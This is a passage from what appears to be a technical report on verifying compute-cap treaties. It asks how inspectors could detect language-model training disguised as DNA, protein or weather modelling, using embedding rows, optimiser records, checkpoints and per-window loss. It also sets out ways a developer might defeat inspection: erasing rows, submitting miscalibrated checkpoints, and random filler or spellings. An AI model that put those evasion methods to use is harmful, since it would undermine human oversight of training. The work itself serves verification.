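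*How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to a byte-level DNA model. It examined four language models that include all 256 bytes as fallback entries. In each model, 13 of the upper 128 bytes had rows far shorter than the rest, and these were exactly the 13 values that UTF-8 never uses. In Qwen3.8-27B, the padding rows had a typical length of 0.23, compared with 0.93 for ordinary tokens. Three rare bytes that did not occur in a 540-megabyte sample of public text still had rows between 0.70 and 0.95 long. The weights can therefore reveal tokens too rare to appear in a sample of the data.

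Row length doesn't work as a measure in some models. The first version of OLMo was trained without weight decay, so Land and Bartolo had to use its output rows instead. OLMo 2 exempts the embedding matrix from weight decay. GPT-NeoX's training code applies weight decay only to rows in use, so its unused rows keep roughly their starting length, but Land and Bartolo found that a low length still predicted unused entries well.

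Long rows can also mislead. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a 2025 blog post, found about 936 short rows in gpt-oss, mostly for reserved tokens and unused bytes. But some of the longest rows belong to rare Chinese phrases from spam and adult websites. The model recognised some such phrases when asked to translate them, but failed on many others. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that many of the longest output rows in GPT-2 also belong to rare tokens.

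Groups of similar output rows are easy to misread too. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) found that the tightest group in Google's Gemma-2-2B consists of English words spelled with the long s, which printers abandoned around 1800, and concludes that Gemma's training data included a lot of old books. However, Land and Bartolo had already found many long-s entries among the under-trained tokens of earlier Gemma models. Unused output rows point in the same direction, so the tight group may well mean that Gemma's training hardly used these words. An inspector who finds a group of English rows in a declared DNA model should first measure their distance from rows known to be unused.

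### A DNA model with a byte vocabulary

None of these tests covered a scientific model. What follows applies the method to one and is not a published result.

If a DNA model has 512 rows, like Evo 2, and its training data are stored as 8-bit numbers, the data cannot contain tokens 256 to 511, so those rows provide a baseline for both indicators. If the developer used only the letters A, C, G, T and N and a few control tokens, about ten of the other 256 rows should look trained. The rest should look like the baseline, and if dozens of them looked trained, that would need an explanation.

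Evo 2's lower-case nucleotides, joining marks and capital-letter classification tags explain a few dozen trained rows. Ordinary English would also train the rows for lower-case letters such as *e*, *i* and *o*, which the nucleotides and tags don't use.

If a model has separate input and output matrices, comparing them can provide a further check. Evo 2's training code excludes the tags from the loss, so the model is never trained to predict a letter that occurs only in tags. In a model trained this way, the letter's input row should look trained and its output row unused. If the output row also looked trained, the model would have learned to predict that letter, contrary to the developer's account.

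The check should be sensitive to small amounts of text. Suppose English made up 0.1 per cent of 9.3 trillion training tokens. About one English character in ten is an *e*, so the row for *e* would receive updates from roughly 900 million occurrences. An inspector could also count byte values in the captured batches, but the weights reflect the whole run, including uncaptured batches.

A trained row shows that a token occurred in the training data, but not why. For example, file headers left in a DNA database by mistake would train the rows for ordinary letters. Land and Bartolo found that some control tokens meant to stay out of the data had apparently been trained, probably because web pages and code about language models mention them. The inspector should therefore ask the developer where the unexpected symbols came from, then look for them in the raw files.

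The same approach would settle the question about ESMC's 31 spare rows. In Carbon-3B, nearly all the English rows should look unused if its developers initialized them randomly. If the developers copied them from Qwen3, the rows would have looked trained from the beginning, and the inspector would have to check whether the rows changed afterwards.

### Amino-acid frequencies

A more ambitious check would compare the weights with how often each symbol should occur. Leucine, for example, makes up about 10 per cent of the amino acids in proteins, and tryptophan about 1 per cent. Text re-encoded as amino acids might not match these frequencies, and an inspector could see the mismatch if the weights reflected how often each symbol occurred in training.

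Nobody appears to have tested this on a protein model, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that row length would not work. In three of their four models, rows get longer as tokens become more common, up to a point, then get shorter. Frequencies estimated from row length were off by a factor of about 4 in Qwen3.8-27B and by 50 or more in two other models. The lengths of the most common single-byte tokens showed only that training had used them heavily. Each of the 20 amino acids is at least that common in a protein dataset, and their frequencies differ by a factor of only about ten.

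The output head may be more useful. NVIDIA's ESM-2 code adds a learned constant, called a *bias*, to each token's score. If training could adjust only the biases, it would set them to the logarithms of the token frequencies, up to a shared constant. Leucine's bias would then be higher than tryptophan's by ln 10, or about 2.3. In a full model, other weights also help match the frequencies, so the pattern would be less clear. The inspector could instead hide every letter of a sequence and see whether the model's predictions resemble the usual amino acid frequencies in proteins. Both ideas are untested, and a developer could choose an encoding that reproduces the frequencies.

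### Optimiser records

The optimiser's saved state can distinguish trained entries from unused ones without a threshold. Adam, the most common type of optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradients and one of their squares. The gradient of an unused input row is exactly zero at every step, so both averages stay at zero. A nonzero average in a spare row means that its token occurred in training.

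Liu and colleagues use the same fact to explain why some short rows get stuck in later training, but not to inspect a model. The check does not work for models with tied input and output embeddings, because the output layer gives every row a gradient at every step.

It also reaches back only a limited number of steps. After a token's last appearance, the average of the squares is multiplied by a fixed factor at each step, often 0.95 or 0.999. An average that starts at 10^-10 falls below the smallest number a standard 32-bit format can store after about 1,600 steps with the first factor, or 80,000 with the second. A developer who trained on text only at the beginning of a long run could therefore have optimiser records that show no trace of it at the end, so the inspector needs records from throughout the run.

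### Input channels

Weather and physics models have no vocabulary, but the same reasoning applies to their first layer, which has a set of weights for each input channel. Training changes the weights of a channel that carries varying data, while the weights of a channel that is always zero receive no gradient and either decay or keep their starting values.

With ATLAS, for example, an inspector who has the weights could check whether training used the 75th channel, which is missing from the published list. This check is also untested, and it can't show what a channel contains. A channel labelled as humidity but filled with text would look as trained as a real humidity channel, and so would a channel with the same non-zero value everywhere, which carries no information.

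### Erased rows and the use of checkpoints

A developer can edit the weights before handing them over. In MiniCPM5-2B, which Zhang and colleagues examined, the input rows of 478 reserved tokens are exactly zero and their output rows are all identical. Training would not normally produce either pattern, so an inspector could tell that someone had reset the rows, but not what the rows had held before. This developer probably had nothing to hide, but one who did could copy the lengths and directions of real padding rows, which would be much harder to notice.

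Developers can also delete rows from the embedding matrix. Zhang and colleagues turned Qwen3.8-27B into a byte-level model by discarding every row except those for single bytes and special symbols. An inspector who saw only the resulting model would find no trace of the other roughly 248,000 rows in its embedding matrix.

Deleting entries from a learned vocabulary may leave traces in the tokenizer. In *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026) tested whether an outsider could tell that a particular dataset had helped to build a tokenizer, and found the evidence mainly in rare entries. When they removed those entries, the tokenizer split the dataset's words into smaller pieces, and an outsider who knew about the removal could use this pattern to detect the dataset. A fixed list of amino-acid letters doesn't provide this kind of evidence.

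Checkpoints from the whole run make erasure much harder. In a model with separate input and output embedding matrices, weight decay shrinks an unused input row without changing its direction, and the decay formula gives the row's exact length at every step. The inspector can therefore calculate the expected value of every number in the row and compare it with each checkpoint. A difference larger than rounding error means that the token occurred or that someone edited the row. If the developer did not apply weight decay to the embeddings, the row should not change at all.

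In a model that uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings, every row changes at every training step, so the inspector has to compare the spare rows with those of dummy entries that were added to the vocabulary and never used. A spare row that moves away from the dummy rows was probably used in training, and the checkpoint where it starts to do so shows roughly when that use began.

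To defeat this comparison, the developer would have to disguise the rows in every checkpoint and restore them before training continued. If the inspector reran training from a disguised checkpoint, using the method Baker and colleagues propose, the result should not match the next checkpoint. Checkpoints help only if the developer commits to them during training, for example by handing over their hashes.

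Even with a complete and genuine set of checkpoints, checking which vocabulary entries were trained can't reveal text written in ordinary scientific symbols. A developer who encodes English as strings of the 20 common amino acids trains the same entries that protein data would, and leaves the spare ones untouched. Other weights may contain evidence of the text, but methods for extracting it are at an early stage. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) uses a model's weights to select public text that could stand in for its fine-tuning data, and concludes that how much weights reveal about training data is still unknown.

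## What it costs to train on text through a scientific interface

A developer can still train a model on text re-encoded in a small scientific vocabulary, but the re-encoded text is longer, so training on it takes more computing. An inspector can estimate how much more, and from that how good a language model the developer could train in a run of a given size.

### Counting the symbols

A symbol chosen from V possibilities carries at most log₂ V bits, so a byte of text (8 bits) needs at least four nucleotides or two amino-acid letters. A group of six nucleotides has 4,096 possible values, so it can hold up to one and a half bytes.

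The comparison with a language model depends on how much text a subword token holds. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) gives an average of 4.4 bytes for Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) gives 4.57 bytes for the same tokenizer on plain English, a difference that changes the results below by only 4 per cent. At four nucleotides per byte, the text in a 4.4-byte token fills 4 × 4.4 = 17.6 nucleotides.

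For a model of a given size, the computing grows in proportion to sequence length. Attention, which exchanges information between positions, grows faster, but Pagnoni and colleagues point out that other layers account for most of the computing in large models. Dividing a run's FLOP by the number of symbols per subword token therefore gives the FLOP of an ordinary language-model run on the same text.

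| Vocabulary | Bits per symbol | Symbols per subword token | Ordinary equivalent of a 10^24 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nucleotides | 2 | 17.6 | 5.7 × 10^22 |
| 20 amino acids | 4.32 | 8.8 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 256 bytes | 8 | 4.4 | 2.3 × 10^23 |
| 4,096 groups of nucleotides | 12 | 2.9 | 3.4 × 10^23 |

For comparison, OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020.

Limisiewicz and colleagues found that the best use of a given amount of computing is to train on about 60 bytes of English per weight, almost regardless of how much text each token holds. By that rule, the best model to train with 10^24 FLOP on ordinary text would have 110 billion weights and see 6.6 trillion bytes. If the developer wrote the text as nucleotides, the best model for the same computing would still be a substantial language model, with 26 billion weights and 1.6 trillion bytes of text.

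All four equivalents are below 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for the ban in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. To get as much language training as the ban is meant to prevent, a developer would need an exempt run of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP with nucleotides, 8.8 × 10^24 with amino acids or 2.9 × 10^24 with the 4,096 groups. An authority could therefore put a ceiling on exempt runs too, and set it higher for smaller vocabularies. A developer could still use runs below that ceiling to avoid the approval that the draft requires above 10^22 FLOP.

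The same arithmetic gives the effect of restricting Evo 2's vocabulary. If every token were a byte of text, Evo 2's 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP would be equivalent to 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP of ordinary language training. If the vocabulary were limited to nucleotides, they would be equivalent to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

A small vocabulary has other drawbacks. A model that can take in 8,192 nucleotides at a time could fit only about 465 subword tokens of text, or roughly 350 words. The finished model would also need about 18 steps to write what a normal language model writes in one. The developer might be able to avoid the second problem by fitting new input and output layers after training.

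### How the count compares with trained models

The count assumes that a model learns equally well from text in any form. Researchers have tested this mainly with byte-level models, which process four or five symbols for each subword token. Pagnoni and colleagues cite an early one, Google's ByT5, as evidence that training directly on bytes takes too much compute to be practical at large scale because the sequences are so long. *Bolmo* (2025) reports that all leading language models still used subword tokens at the end of 2025.

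Limisiewicz and colleagues measured the penalty by training about 1,300 models with 50 million to 7 billion weights. They compared the models by loss in bits per byte of text, which doesn't depend on the vocabulary. The table shows the lowest loss they reached at four training budgets. The models in the third and fourth columns use a design that can group bytes internally, but the researchers set the group size to one byte for the third column.

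| Training FLOP | Plain transformer, one character at a time | Single bytes | Groups of 4 bytes | Ordinary subword tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.268 | 1.179 | 1.103 | 1.064 |
| 10^20 | 1.052 | 1.016 | 0.960 | 0.946 |
| 10^21 | 0.925 | 0.901 | 0.869 | 0.866 |
| 2 × 10^21 | 0.903 | 0.874 | 0.848 | 0.848 |

Interpolating between the budgets gives the compute a subword model needs to match each result. At 2 × 10^21 FLOP, the character model matches a subword model trained with about a sixth of that compute, and the single-byte model matches one trained with about two-fifths. Counting symbols predicts a little over a fifth for both, so for single-byte symbols the count is right to within a factor of about two. The character model is at a disadvantage because, at every character, it has to score all 148,000 entries in a vocabulary built to cover many scripts.

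The penalty shrinks as training compute grows. At 10^20 FLOP, the character model needed eight times as much compute as a subword model, and the single-byte model needed four and a half times as much. But the largest runs in these experiments are 500 times smaller than 10^24 FLOP, so the penalty at that size is uncertain.

A plain byte-level model can also make some use of the extra computing. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained byte and subword transformers with 200 million to 3 billion weights. The byte models had lower loss than subword models of equal size, but higher loss when both used equal computing. Running the text through a subword model's layers four times closed most of the gap at equal size, which suggests that the byte models' advantage came from the additional computing. Under a cap on FLOP, the comparison at equal computing is the relevant one,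 so subword models still do better.

A small vocabulary has drawbacks besides longer sequences. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) added features of subword models to byte models one at a time. According to the paper, the biggest drawback of byte models is usually that they process less text per unit of computing. But it also finds that subword boundaries help a model learn, apparently because they often match meaningful parts of words. A model that receives text as nucleotides gets no such boundaries and also has to learn where each byte begins.

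None of these experiments gave a model as little as two bits of text per symbol. Limisiewicz and colleagues fitted a curve to their results for groups of 1 to 12 bytes. Extended down to two bits, or a quarter of a byte, the curve implies that at a budget of 10^20 FLOP a model would need more than 20 times as much compute as one with the best group size. Counting symbols gives a factor of about 15. Nucleotides may therefore need more extra compute than the symbol count suggests, but there are no data to support the curve in that range.

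### Grouping symbols inside the model

A developer can avoid most of the penalty by making the model combine symbols before its main layers. The Byte Latent Transformer of Pagnoni and colleagues does this in four steps:

1. A separate small model, with about 100 million weights, reads the text and estimates how hard each next byte is to predict. A new group starts wherever the difficulty passes a threshold, often at the beginning of a word.
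2. A small encoder reads the bytes and turns each group into one row of numbers.
3. A large transformer processes the rows. It holds most of the weights but runs only once per group.
4. A small decoder turns the results back into bytes.

When groups average 4.5 bytes, the large transformer takes about as many steps as it would with subword tokens. Pagnoni and colleagues trained a version with 8 billion weights on 4.5 trillion bytes and compared it with a Llama 3 model trained on the same data with the same amount of computing. The byte model averaged 61.1 per cent on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, against 60.0 per cent for the subword model. This small lead is little evidence that the byte model is better, because they had lowered its threshold after training, which improved its scores but made it slower to run. The experiment does show that a model with only 256 symbols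 can score about as well as one with 128,000.

Later results are consistent with this. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that the gap between groups of four bytes and subword tokens almost disappears at their largest budget. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) tested the simpler method of cutting text into fixed-length groups. It compared a byte model with a subword model, each with 350 million weights and trained on the same 10 billion bytes with nearly equal computing. The byte model was better at manipulating characters, the subword model was better at factual recall and two multiple-choice tests, and they tied on the remaining tests.

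*Bolmo* presents a family of open byte-level models that also group bytes and perform about as well as the best subword models. Its developers converted existing subword models instead of training from scratch. Conversion takes little compute, but it would not help a developer evade a cap, because someone would have to train the subword model first.

These models all read ordinary bytes. In the closest published test of a less efficient alphabet, Limisiewicz and colleagues inserted a dummy byte between every two bytes of English text, which doubled its length without adding information. The best group size rose from 3.7 bytes to 7.0, so each group still held nearly as much real text as before. At 10^20 FLOP, the loss was 0.984 bits per original byte, compared with 0.960 for normal English. By interpolation, doubling the length of the text required about 1.5 times as much compute. Without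 grouping, it would have required about twice as much by a simple count.

The extra computing needed for text written as nucleotides can be estimated from each part's share of the total. In the largest model in that study, with groups of four bytes, the large transformer does 87 per cent of the computing per byte, and the parts that handle individual bytes do the other 13 per cent. If each byte became four nucleotides and the groups held the same text, only the second share would quadruple, and the total would rise to 0.87 + 4 × 0.13 = 1.39 times the original. This is probably too low, because the same calculation for the doubled English gives about 1.3, less than the 1.5 in the experiment. Even so, the increase would be far below the factor of 17.6 for a model without grouping, and a 10^24 FLOP run could provide more than half as much language training as an ordinary one. A ceiling based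 on vocabulary size is therefore safe only for models that don't group symbols.

Grouping changes the list of tensor shapes, which helps the inspector. The largest model of Limisiewicz and colleagues has 32 layers of width 4,096 between an eight-layer encoder and an eight-layer decoder, both of width 1,024, and additional matrices connect the two widths. The Byte Latent Transformer also has large lookup tables for runs of three to eight bytes, and its preprocessing code needs a separate small model to place the group boundaries. In the byte models of Wang and colleagues, four such tables have 32,768 rows each, although the vocabulary has only 256 entries. Fixed-length groups need no boundary model, but the layers that combine and separate the symbols must still be in the file or the code.

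Wang and colleagues also found a kind of grouping that does not show in the tensor shapes. Their plain byte models learned on their own to gather information about a stretch of text at a few positions. In a 28-layer model, the researchers could restrict seven of the later layers to these summaries without retraining, with little loss in performance. But during normal training every layer still runs at every byte, so this grouping saves no computation.

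One method saves computing without adding layers. For the first 30 per cent of training, Wang and colleagues averaged the input vectors of every four neighbouring symbols and trained the model to predict the next four together. Over the whole run, the model saw 1.9 times as much text in the same number of training steps. An inspector would have to find this step in the training code, because the finished model has the same shape with or without it.

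A grouping design in a declared DNA model doesn't prove that the model was trained on text. DNA sequences are long too, and researchers have good reasons to shorten them. Wang and colleagues cite dnaHNet, a hierarchical model for DNA, alongside byte-level language models. The inspector should ask the developer to explain the group sizes in biological terms and should not rely on the vocabulary's inefficiency for text as a safeguard.

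### Learning language from pictures of text

Counting symbols doesn't work for weather and physics models, because each position in their grids can hold hundreds of numbers. Research on images of text gives a better idea of what these models could learn.

*Language Modelling with Pixels* (2022) introduced PIXEL, a language model that receives text as an image instead of as tokens made of letters. A program draws the text as a strip 16 pixels high and 8,464 pixels long and cuts it into 529 square patches. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels in three colours, or 768 numbers. The input layer treats these patches the same way a weather transformer treats its own. According to *Pixology* (2024), the training data were images of text from the English Wikipedia and a collection of books.

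*Text Rendering Strategies for Pixel Language Models* (2023) describes training PIXEL by hiding a quarter of the patches, in runs of up to six, and having the model predict the missing pixels from the rest. A full strip needs about as much memory as the longest input of BERT, an earlier language model that uses subword tokens. PIXEL was only slightly weaker than BERT on languages written in the Latin alphabet, so a grid model had learned a good deal of language without a text vocabulary.

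Drawing the letters as images avoids the problem with squared error, where a model unsure between A and Y predicts M. If a pixel is black in an A and white in a Y, the best prediction is a shade of grey that matches the probability of an A, so the blurred output still contains the probabilities of the letters. PIXEL fills in gaps in existing text and doesn't generate new text. Its successor PixelGPT, from *Autoregressive Pre-Training on Pixels and Texts* (2024), learns to predict the next patch of the image, which is closer to how a chatbot generates text.

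Drawn text makes a sequence only about one and a half times as long as subword tokens would, if each patch shows about three letters. But it uses the numbers in each patch very inefficiently, which limits how much text a fixed set of weather records could hold. The 57,000 global states in GraphCast's development data would make about 620 million patches in ATLAS's format. At three letters per patch, that is 1.9 billion letters, or roughly 420 million subword tokens, far too few to train a capable language model. Simulated weather has no such limit, so the inspector should compare the number of declared states with the length of the real record and ask where any extra states came from. Drawn text is also easy to recognise, because anyone who displays the grid as a picture can read it.

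Newer models pack text into images much more densely. *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) presents a model from the company DeepSeek that reads images of documents. An encoder turns each image into "vision tokens", rows of numbers that a language model processes. The system could recover more than ten text tokens from each vision token. At that ratio, text given as images would take up fewer tokens in the language model's input than the same text given as subword tokens.

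Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, tested how much of this ability came from the images. When they altered words and sentences so that the model couldn't guess them from context, its accuracy fell from about 90 per cent to 20 per cent. It failed completely at around 10,000 text tokens. Much of the apparent compression therefore depends on the model already knowing the language. DeepSeek-OCR is good evidence that images can carry text to a language model, but it is weak evidence that a model could learn language from images packed so densely. It also outputs text tokens, so an inspector would still find a text vocabulary there.

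Research on models trained purely on pixels still addresses basic questions. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) examines how reliably these models learn tasks and how many labelled examples they need.

### Training on compressed text

The table of costs assumes 8 bits for each byte of text, but English contains much less information per byte. The best models in the experiments of Limisiewicz and colleagues had a loss of about 0.85 bits per byte, and a compression program can use a model's predictions to shorten a text to nearly the length its loss implies. If a model could learn from compressed text, it would avoid most of the extra tokens that a small vocabulary requires.

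Lester and colleagues (2024), in *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text*, tested whether language models can learn from compressed text. They first trained a byte model with 3 million weights and used its predictions to compress English web pages by *arithmetic coding*, which gives predictable letters very few bits and surprising ones more. They then trained larger models, with 25 million to 2 billion weights, on the compressed data.

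| Form of the text | Reduction in bits | What the models learned |
|---|---|---|
| Subword tokens | 2.3 times | The most, with a loss of 0.87 bits per byte at 2 billion weights |
| Arithmetic coding, restarted every 16 bits | 2.7 times | Nearly as much, with a loss of 0.94 |
| Gzip, a common compression program | 2.2 times | A little, with a higher loss than the small byte model |
| Arithmetic coding with fixed letter frequencies | 1.7 times | Nothing |
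| Arithmetic coding of long passages | 5.5 times | Nothing |

Whatever their size, the models learned nothing and gave every token the same probability. The difficulty seems to lie in arithmetic coding itself. The meaning of each bit depends on everything before it, so a model would have to repeat a long and very precise calculation to follow the text. Good compression also removes patterns that a model could learn, which makes the output look almost random. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models also failed on the version with fixed letter frequencies, which compresses poorly and leaves many patterns.

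Two further experiments support this explanation. Lester and colleagues trained a model to write out passages from their compressed versions. It predicted 77.0 per cent of the bytes correctly, compared with 76.9 per cent for a model that never saw the compressed versions. They also trained models on individual bits, to test whether grouping them into 8-bit tokens had caused the problem. The loss stayed at the level of random guessing. They think much larger models are unlikely to suddenly succeed.

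Restarting the compression every 16 bits made the text learnable because each short block can be decoded without the rest. With longer blocks, the models learned the beginning of each block but little about the end, and at 64 and 128 bits they learned almost nothing.

In a run declared as scientific, full compression would have reduced the nucleotides needed per subword token of text from 17.6 to about 3, but the models could not learn from fully compressed text. The learnable version would need about 7, if it worked with nucleotides at all. The best results needed a vocabulary of 65,536 entries, so that each block was a single token. When the researchers split each block into two tokens from a vocabulary of 256, the smallest model's loss rose from 1.29 to 1.47 bits per byte on the same amount of text. A nucleotide vocabulary would split each block into eight tokens, which the study did not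 test. An inspector who wants a cautious estimate for a DNA model that does not group nucleotides into larger tokens can therefore use 7, which makes 10^24 FLOP equivalent to about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP of ordinary language training.

More recent work on milder ways of shortening text also finds a limit. In the experiments of Limisiewicz and colleagues, groups of 12 bytes gave a higher loss than groups of four at every compute budget, and the best group size fell from 3.7 bytes at 10^20 FLOP to 3.3 at 2 × 10^21. These models grouped plain text and did not compress it, so the comparison with Lester and colleagues is indirect. But nothing in the results suggests that larger training runs would make denser text easier to learn.

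## Recognising encoded text in the data stream and the training loss

Writing English in scientific symbols makes it longer but no less predictable. A model that learns the text will predict most of the symbols almost perfectly, which no model can do for ordinary DNA or protein. An inspector can look for this in the loss, which every training program already calculates.

### Why encoded text has a low loss

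A developer could write each byte of text as four nucleotides, with A for the bits 00, C for 01, G for 10 and T for 11. The word "the" and the space after it would become CTCA CGGA CGCC AGAA. Anyone who knows the code can turn the nucleotides back into the text, so the two versions contain the same information.

Wang and colleagues prove that any two reversible encodings of the same source have the same total entropy. A reversible encoding gives each possible text its own encoded version, which has the same probability as the text. Entropy, the average number of bits a perfect predictor would still need to identify the text, depends only on those probabilities, so encoding doesn't change it. A longer encoding spreads the same total over more symbols. If a text has *b* bits of information per byte and the code uses *k* symbols per byte, the average is *b*/*k* bits per symbol.

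*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) introduced H-Net, a design that groups symbols inside the model, and compared it with other designs on several kinds of data. On English, the losses ranged from 0.72 to 0.86 bits per byte. Using a cautious round figure of 0.9, English written as four nucleotides per byte should average about 0.23 bits per symbol (0.9 ÷ 4). Chinese would average slightly less, and computer code, at about 0.32 bits per byte, only 0.08.

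The proof applies to a perfect predictor. A real model's loss also includes its own errors and depends on how much context it can use, as Wang and colleagues point out. But a high loss would help the developer only if the model had learned very little. Compression results from Lester and colleagues suggest that letter frequencies alone bring English down to about 4.7 bits per byte, or 1.2 bits per nucleotide. A model with a loss of 1.4 bits per nucleotide on encoded English would not even have learned how common each letter is.

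### What real DNA and proteins score

Compression programs provide one estimate of the information in DNA, because a well-compressed file is not much larger than the information it contains. *DNA-COMPACT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2013) compared several such programs on bacteria, yeast and human chromosomes. DNA models provide another estimate. The H-Net paper includes models trained on the human genome, and *BEND 2.0* (Bjerregaard, Antoniadis and colleagues, 2026) tested already trained models on 512 stretches of it. Papers on models often report *perplexity*, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, so the table converts perplexity back to bits.

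| Data | Source of the estimate | Bits per nucleotide |
|---|---|---|
| Four letters, equally likely | Arithmetic | 2 |
| Yeast | Compression | 1.84 |
| Bacteria | Compression | 1.72 |
| Human chromosomes 2, 13, 22 and X | Compression | 1.49–1.66 |
| Human genome | H-Net and simpler models | 1.43–1.47 |
| Human genome, one hidden letter | Evo 2 with 20 billion weights | 1.39 |
| Human Y chromosome | Compression | 1.13 |
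| English, four nucleotides per byte | Language models and arithmetic | 0.18–0.23 |

Bacterial and yeast DNA score close to the maximum, while human DNA scores about a quarter below it. Even the Y chromosome, which is unusually repetitive, scores about five times as high as encoded English.

The gap is similar for proteins. English encoded at two amino-acid letters per byte should average 0.45 bits per letter, against a maximum of 4.32. Meta reported perplexities for ESM-2 that ranged from 10.45 for the smallest model to 6.37 for the largest, which is 3.4 to 2.7 bits per hidden letter. The comparison is less exact here because ESM-2 predicts each hidden letter from the letters on both sides, which gives it more information than a model that reads from left to right. Encoded English should also be easier to predict this way, so its loss would probably be below 0.45.

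In a vocabulary of six-nucleotide groups, each group can hold 12 bits, or one and a half bytes. Encoded English has a loss of 1.35 bits per group, while real DNA has a loss of roughly 9 to 11. Encoded English has 10 or 11 per cent of the maximum loss in all these alphabets, so an inspector can use the same measure for each, the loss divided by the maximum.

### Losses for each stretch of data

The average loss over a whole run is nearly useless for this test. If 5 per cent of the symbols encode English at 0.225 bits each and the rest are DNA at 1.9 bits, the average is 0.95 × 1.9 + 0.05 × 0.225 = 1.82 bits. This is only 0.08 bits lower than for DNA alone, and the human chromosomes in the table differ from one another by up to twice as much. Yet in a run of 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the size of Evo 2's, 5 per cent would hold 116 gigabytes of text.

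The inspector therefore needs separate losses for small parts of the data. The training program calculates a loss for each symbol before averaging, so it can save subtotals with little extra computation. The inspector can also load a checkpoint, run captured batches through it and calculate the losses independently. It is better to average the losses over fixed windows of perhaps 1,000 nucleotides than over the developer's own documents, since a developer could put a page of text in the middle of a long genome.

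A window of 1,000 nucleotides holds 250 bytes of text, or about 45 words, which is enough to distinguish encoded text from ordinary DNA by its average loss. In a byte model with a billion weights, Wang and colleagues found that 57 per cent of bytes had a loss below 0.1 bits, while 7 per cent, mostly near the start of a word or similar unit, had a loss above 4 bits. These figures suggest a standard deviation of no more than about 2 bits per byte. Over 250 bytes, chance would move the average by about 2 ÷ √250 = 0.13 bits per byte, or 0.03 bits per nucleotide. The real variation is larger, because neighbouring bytes are not independent and some texts are harder to predict than others, but the gap between text and ordinary DNA is more than one bit per nucleotide.

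Honest developers calculate training loss in different ways. The DNA model in *DNACHUNKER* (2026) gives every nucleotide in a known repeat a weight of 0.1 and every other nucleotide a weight of 1, so that easily memorised repeats do not dominate. If a developer using such a scheme labelled encoded text as repeats, the text would hardly affect the logged average, so the inspector should ask for the unweighted loss.

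The measured loss also depends on how the inspector queries the model. When Bjerregaard and colleagues hid one nucleotide at a time from NTv3, a DNA model, they measured a loss of 2.20 bits, worse than the 2 bits expected from uniform guessing. When they hid another 12 per cent of the sequence, as the model's developers had done in training, the loss fell to 1.38. For another model, GENERATORv2, they reduced the loss from 2.17 to 1.71 by making the predicted probabilities more even, without changing which nucleotide was ranked most likely. A developer could therefore submit a badly calibrated checkpoint to make text look less predictable than it was during training. To avoid this, the inspector should measure the loss with the training code's procedure and check the result against the training log.

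Memorised data produce the opposite error. *Gene42* (2025) reports perplexities of 1.61 to 1.85 for a model of human DNA, which is only 0.69 to 0.89 bits per nucleotide. The paper describes the best of these results as performance on the training data, so it may partly reflect memorisation. To avoid this error, the inspector can score each batch with the last checkpoint saved before the model trained on it. If the developer goes through the data several times, the checkpoint should come from before the first pass.

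### Repetitive DNA

Genomes contain many stretches that are easy to predict. Some repeat a short sequence over and over, and others are copies of a longer sequence that occurs in thousands of places. Bjerregaard and colleagues found that DNA models had their greatest advantage over a simple statistical model in windows rich in repeats. *GeneZip* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) excludes DNA far from any gene when comparing losses, partly because the many repeats there make the measure less informative. Losses also vary between other parts of the genome. A small DNA model in the same paper had an average loss of 1.40 bits in exons, the parts of genes that cells keep in the finished RNA, and 1.04 bits in promoters, which help to switch genes on.

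A list of the lowest-loss windows from an honest run would therefore consist mostly of repeats. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) similarly took the most predictable sequence from each of 27 sets of DNA generated by models, and found that 26 failed at least one test for repeats or low complexity. A low loss is thus a reason to examine a window, but not evidence that it contains encoded text.

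Genomic repeats are easy to distinguish from encoded text. A short sequence repeated in a row is obvious when printed, and a scattered repeat from a known species will match many places in its published genome. If the species is new to science, copies of the repeat should at least match one another across the developer's data. Encoded English shows none of these patterns, except in stock phrases and duplicated pages.

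The inspector can also run the suspicious windows through a public DNA model. A model must have trained on similar data to predict a sequence well, as Evo 2's poor predictions for the viruses left out of its training show. Common repeats should therefore have a low loss in both the declared model and the public one, while encoded text should have a low loss only in the declared model. DNA from an unusual group of organisms could produce the same difference, so the inspector would still need to find out where the sequences came from.

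### Filler, random spelling and compression

A developer could raise the loss of encoded text by adding random nucleotides, which no model can predict. Each one has a loss of 2 bits. To bring English from 0.225 bits up to an average of *a* bits, the developer has to lengthen the data by a factor of

(2 − 0.225) / (2 − *a*).

To average 1.9 bits, the developer would have to make the data about 18 times as long. English already takes 17.6 nucleotides per subword token, so the total would be about 310 nucleotides per token. But the factor depends heavily on the declared data. A run declared as human DNA has to average only about 1.45 bits, which the developer could reach by making the data 3.2 times as long.

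This kind of filler still shows up in the loss at each position. If the developer puts it in long blocks, some windows have a loss near 2 bits and others near 0.2. If it alternates with text at fixed intervals, averaging the loss for each position in the cycle will distinguish the two. The developer could scatter the filler unpredictably, but then the model would have trouble telling which nucleotides belong to the text and would probably learn less from the text.

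Random spelling would be a cheaper disguise. The developer would give every character many different spellings of *n* nucleotides each, with more spellings for common characters, and have a program choose among them at random. All groups of *n* nucleotides would then be about equally common. A group can hold 2*n* bits, and the choice of character accounts for 4.7 of them, of which a good language model can predict all but 0.9. The average loss is therefore

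(2*n* − 4.7 + 0.9) / *n* = 2 − 3.8/*n*.

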